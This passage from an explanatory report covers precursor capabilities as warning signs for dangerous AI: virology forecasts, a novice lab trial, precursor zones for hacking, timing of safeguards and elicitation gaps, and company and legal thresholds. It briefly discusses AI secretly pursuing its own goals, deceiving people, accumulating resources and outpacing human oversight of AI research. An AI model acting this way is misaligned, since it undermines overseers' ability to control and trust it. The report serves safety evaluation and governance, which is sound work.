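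Forecasters in the first survey expected models to match experts on the VCT years later than they did, and those in the second expected models to help novices more than they did. A warning system that relied on these judgements would have predicted the test score too late and overestimated the practical help that came with it.

The second survey also gives a rough check on the earlier risk estimates. By then, o3 had matched the virologists, so the 1.5% estimate should have applied if the first group's reasoning was right. But the median forecaster in the second survey put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The second survey involved a different mix of people and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that forecasters found a high VCT score less alarming after a model had achieved one.

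Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical future trials. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The first group of experts had given a slightly higher estimate, 1.5%, for a test score alone.

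### Was the obstacle hands-on skill or bad advice?

One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing repeatedly. If that is what beginners lack, a model could reproduce every published fact about virology and still be of little help to them.

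Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

But novices also had trouble using the models. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although one might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Hong and colleagues point out that test questions use precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Using AI more did not predict success at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped.

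A third explanation is that the advice was wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reanalysed the DNA task using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them before starting the laboratory work. A model could in principle make both choices on a computer.

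The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that they often used those instead:

| Stage of the DNA task | People with AI |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded (21%), which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But just over half of the 60 people who requested materials had a plan that could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out. The new count includes only the 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 succeeded (41%).

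If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. SecureBio is also not neutral, since it helped create the VCT and has argued elsewhere that tacit knowledge matters less than many scientists believe. But its count comes from notes participants made at the time, and Hong and colleagues had also found that the models often gave wrong answers on this task. This task was the only one of the five at which people with AI succeeded less often than people without it.

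The VCT could not have revealed this weakness, because it tests how well a model diagnoses failed experiments, while the novices first needed a correct plan. A high score on one component was weak evidence of success on the whole task, which can fail because one part is missing. The weakness also means that better advice might raise the success rate quickly, without any change in the novices' manual skills.

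### Would newer models help more?

The trial's models are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and respond better to badly written questions. The researchers expect a new trial could show a larger benefit. Their forecast is reasonable, but it is based on tests of the models' advice, and a person would still have to carry out that advice.

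Recent tests also suggest that models still lack some laboratory judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five models the records available at 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genetics and asked what the laboratory should do next. They judged the answers against criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

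One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it. A novice could not supply such a hint, but an experienced biologist might, so the same model could be much more useful to an expert. The scores probably understate how well models handle typical decisions, because Reilly and colleagues made tasks harder when a model solved them too easily.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) also warns that existing tests may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

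After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Those forecasts may be too low if wrong advice caused many of the failures. The forecasters may also have corrected too far after overestimating the 2025 results.

Trials are slow compared with AI development. This trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to one of its authors, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026). Four new leading models appeared while it was running, and AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests still mean what people think they mean.

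Nobody knows whether a trial like this overstates or understates how much AI would help outside it. Participants received a working laboratory and all their materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But they had only eight weeks, and most were still learning how to use the models. The trial also provides little direct evidence about people who already have laboratory training, who may be better at recognising bad advice and need less help to do harm.

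The trial compared AI with no AI, so it could not show whether models with higher VCT scores help more. To test the precursor directly, researchers would have to give different groups models with different scores and see whether laboratory success rose with the score. The author writing for METR says that adding another model is easy once a trial has recruited its participants. But if only about 6% of people finish, each group would need to be several times larger than in 2025, or researchers would have to rely on partial progress.

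## Safety rules that use precursors as warning signs

Several AI companies have decided in advance which test results will make them act, because they have little time between finishing a model and releasing it. Lawmakers have begun to write similar rules. Many of these rules work only if a precursor ability appears early enough for someone to respond.

### How a precursor rule works

A company first names a hazard, such as a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. It then picks an easier ability that it expects models to gain sooner, such as completing an attack on a practice network with no defenders, and tests for that ability at set intervals. When a model passes, the company strengthens its security, restricts access or stops training. The gap between the easier ability and the hazard is the safety margin, and the company has to finish its response before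 models gain the dangerous ability.

Some industries set limits directly on risk. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers such limits more principled than capability thresholds, but argues that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on. It recommends that companies use these estimates to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds.

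A precursor rule treats the precursor as a proxy for a dangerous capability, and the capability as a proxy for risk. Either proxy can be wrong, because a model with the precursor may never gain the capability, and a model that gains it may do little harm if defences are good.

### Sorting precursors by distance

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research define a precursory capability as a simpler skill without which the hazard is impossible, or a "but for" skill. They took the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers trace the chain of events that could lead to an accident. In their example, a thief who wants to rob a vault has to pick the lock, which requires skill with tools, which in turn requires hand-eye coordination.

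Pistillo and Stix sort such skills into zones according to how close they are to a red line, the point at which the risk is unacceptable without safeguards. They illustrate this with an AI system that secretly pursues goals of its own, and they present the result only as a sketch. For hacking, the zones might look like this:

| Zone | What the model can do | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Far | Write working programs | Knowledge of how programs fail |
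| Middle | Find flaws in software | A way to use them |
| Near | Exploit flaws when the usual protections are off | A way past the protections |
| Very near | Take over a practice network with no defenders | Skill at avoiding detection |
| Red line | Break into a well-defended network without help | Nothing |

A developer could, for example, test more often in the middle zone and restrict access in the near one. But models don't move through the zones at a steady pace. They could write programs for years before they were good at finding flaws, but they went from finding flaws in Firefox to exploiting them reliably in a single model generation, in spring 2026.

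If an AI lacks a skill that a hazard requires, that usually rules out the hazard, but having the skill may be very weak evidence for it. Nearly everyone has the hand-eye coordination needed to rob a vault and hardly anyone robs one, so knowing that a person has it barely changes the odds that they are a robber (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Skills closer to the dangerous capability predict it better but leave less time to respond. Vaned feathers, for example, were a better sign of flight than more distant precursors were, but they left less time before flight appeared.

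AI companies were already using lists of precursors in 2024. According to Pistillo and Stix, Anthropic's list for autonomous AI included exploiting software flaws, accumulating resources and deceiving people, while OpenAI's included problem solving and understanding programming. Pistillo and Stix object that such policies rely on capability levels that need not be causally connected. Their scheme would require each skill to depend on the ones before it.

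Pistillo and Stix mainly want companies to disclose precursors sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, but did not publish its safety documentation until August 8. They recommend that companies tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor as soon as they find it in internal tests, and that the institutes guard the information more closely for zones nearer the red line.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes turning the lists into a common standard. Companies' thresholds often use vague terms, such as "meaningfully improved assistance" with building weapons, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a model has reached them. With a standard list, outsiders could check every company's models for the same skills.

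Pistillo acknowledges that experts may not understand AI capabilities well enough to agree on a list of precursors, and that an international standard usually takes about three years. He suggests that companies start with the precursors that experts already agree on and leave the rest to standards bodies. But three years is longer than the best models took to go from struggling with beginner hacking tasks to taking over a simulated network. With a common list, every company would also miss the same precursors.

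### When the warning comes too late

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that precursor rules rest on assumptions nobody has justified. They describe three scenarios. In the intended one, a test detects the precursor while there is still time to add safeguards. In the second, the gap between precursor and hazard is smaller than expected, and the hazard appears before the next test. In the third, there is no warning period, which could happen if a single factor produces both the precursor and the hazard at the same time.

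Whether a warning comes in time depends on three numbers: the gap between precursor and hazard, the interval between tests, and the time the company needs to prepare safeguards. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, then:

**Chance that safeguards are ready = (gap − preparation time) / test interval**

A result above 1 counts as 100%, and a negative result counts as 0%. Suppose that preparing the safeguards takes two months:

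| Gap between precursor and hazard | Tests every month | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 2.5 months | 50% | 17% | 8% |
| 1 month | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is five months, testing every three months always leaves the company enough time to finish its safeguards. If AI progress then becomes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to two and a half months, and the same schedule leaves enough time only about one time in six. If the gap is one month, the company cannot finish in time however often it tests, unless it starts preparing before the precursor appears.

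A third factor might be a new training method that improves many skills at once. This is a particular danger when the precursor is a correlate, an ability that tends to improve along with the hazard without being part of it. A component cannot appear after the hazard that requires it, but the two can appear together if the model already has every other component.

A missed precursor matters less when the danger is misuse, because the company can still test the finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it, as long as nobody steals it first. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model inclined to act badly on its own could do harm during training or while the company's own staff are using it. Testing just before release may be too late to prevent that harm.

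### When a test finds nothing

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type. When other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. If a company had set its threshold at 50%, the model would have crossed it without any further training.

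Defenders of precursor rules can reply that companies should put more effort into elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart agree that testers can have advantages over attackers, because a company can test a version of the model that has had no safety training or train a copy on the dangerous task. But the company must keep attackers from getting the same access, and it can't train a model on examples of an attack that nobody has invented yet.

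Companies do not always use the elicitation methods they have. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had run some tests without basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. It judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

More frequent testing helps a company notice a precursor sooner but leaves less time to do each test well. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In the example with a five-month gap, that change would halve the chance of being ready in time, unless the better tests also detected the precursor at an earlier stage.

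Companies can also widen the margin between the warning and the hazard by acting when a model gains an easier ability than the dangerous one. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a "scaling buffer" meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale between the two. That increase takes about nine months if scale grows tenfold a year, and less than five if it grows a hundredfold. But the company acknowledged in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one subject to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence.

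A wider margin also causes more false alarms, because more models will have the easier ability without being close to the hazard. After several false alarms, a company may be tempted to raise its threshold. None of these remedies helps with a hazard that nobody has thought to test for. A company therefore has good reason to act when a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, but much less reason to carry on when it fails.

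### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic is the best-documented recent case of a company reaching such a threshold. The hazard is AI that speeds up AI research so much that people can no longer oversee it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards only while a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that required stronger ones.

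By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the research threshold, and its judgements were more subjective than it liked. It rewrote the policy that month, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause, and began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's argument about automated research did not adequately support the company's conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had overlooked that research might speed up substantially at an earlier stage.

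Anthropic has since revised the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or other resources.

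In August Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

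Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Anthropic had therefore applied its rule to a forecast. By November 30, it had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

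A doubling in the pace of progress is a component in Pistillo and Stix's sense, because progress cannot become ten times as fast without first becoming twice as fast. It is also an early stage of the hazard itself, so watching for it is more like detecting the hazard early than predicting it from a harmless skill. Any estimate of how much time remains after the doubling is a guess.

It is hard to tell even whether the doubling has happened. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and the lower end would not meet the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence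 that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping other developers.

The pace of progress may also be a late sign. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, uses a simple model in which new methods depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

**Speed-up of labour = (speed-up in finding better methods)²**

She estimates that methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, since progress also depends on the computing power used for training. For that to happen, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. By the same calculation, when AI had only doubled the speed of their work, methods would improve 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by even less.

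A company could therefore get an earlier warning by measuring how much faster its researchers worked, but this is hard to measure too. In May, METR objected that Anthropic's survey of its staff was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

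### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. When a model reaches High in a dangerous subject, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

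The company has since had to act on the upper level. On August 7, it announced it had paused parts of its development of a model called Astra after internal tests showed significant progress in programming and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The tests detected this before release, but by then the model already had the capability the upper level was meant to identify.

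The High level can serve as a precursor of the Critical level. It is nearly a component of it, because a model capable of the most serious attacks can usually carry out easier ones too. But the time between the two levels is not fixed, and a model that improves quickly could pass both between two rounds of testing.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. In October, the forecasting company FutureSearch judged that Google DeepMind was well short of its alert thresholds for AI research, and gave a 31% chance that the lab would report crossing one before the end of 2027. Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its critical capability levels for AI research as not reached.

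An alert based on test scores relies on a correlate of the hazard. A higher score suggests the critical level is nearer, but the tested tasks need not be parts of the hazard. Better elicitation could also raise the score suddenly, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. FutureSearch's figure includes a date and a probability, so people will be able to compare it with the outcome.

### Precursors in law

The European Union's AI Act uses computing power as a warning sign. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale, if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Pistillo and Stix note that a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so this sign can appear before training starts.

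The computing power used to train a model correlates only roughly with dangerous capabilities. It doesn't indicate which hazard to expect, and as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less of it. Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only as a first filter to pick out models that need closer testing. Limits based on pretraining loss would have similar weaknesses.

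The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a duty to forecast risks. Under the second draft, as Pistillo describes it, companies would give their best estimates of when risks might arise, for example as a range of dates or a set of probabilities. Under the final code, published in July 2025, companies must still estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached, and explain their assumptions.

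The code lets each company decide what to base these estimates on, so an estimate could rest on a component of the dangerous capability, a correlate of it, or a guess. Such dates can be far off, as they were when experts expected models to match virologists after 2030. Still, regulators could compare the written estimates with what happens and eventually learn which companies and methods forecast well.

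In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits.

These precursors are guesses, because nobody has built a superintelligent system and so nobody can count how often the listed traits came first or calculate a likelihood ratio. Reason argues that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. If so, it would ban many systems that might never lead to superintelligence. Supporters could accept those false alarms if they believe that missing one real case would do far more damage, which is the same reason Australia turns away harmless plants.
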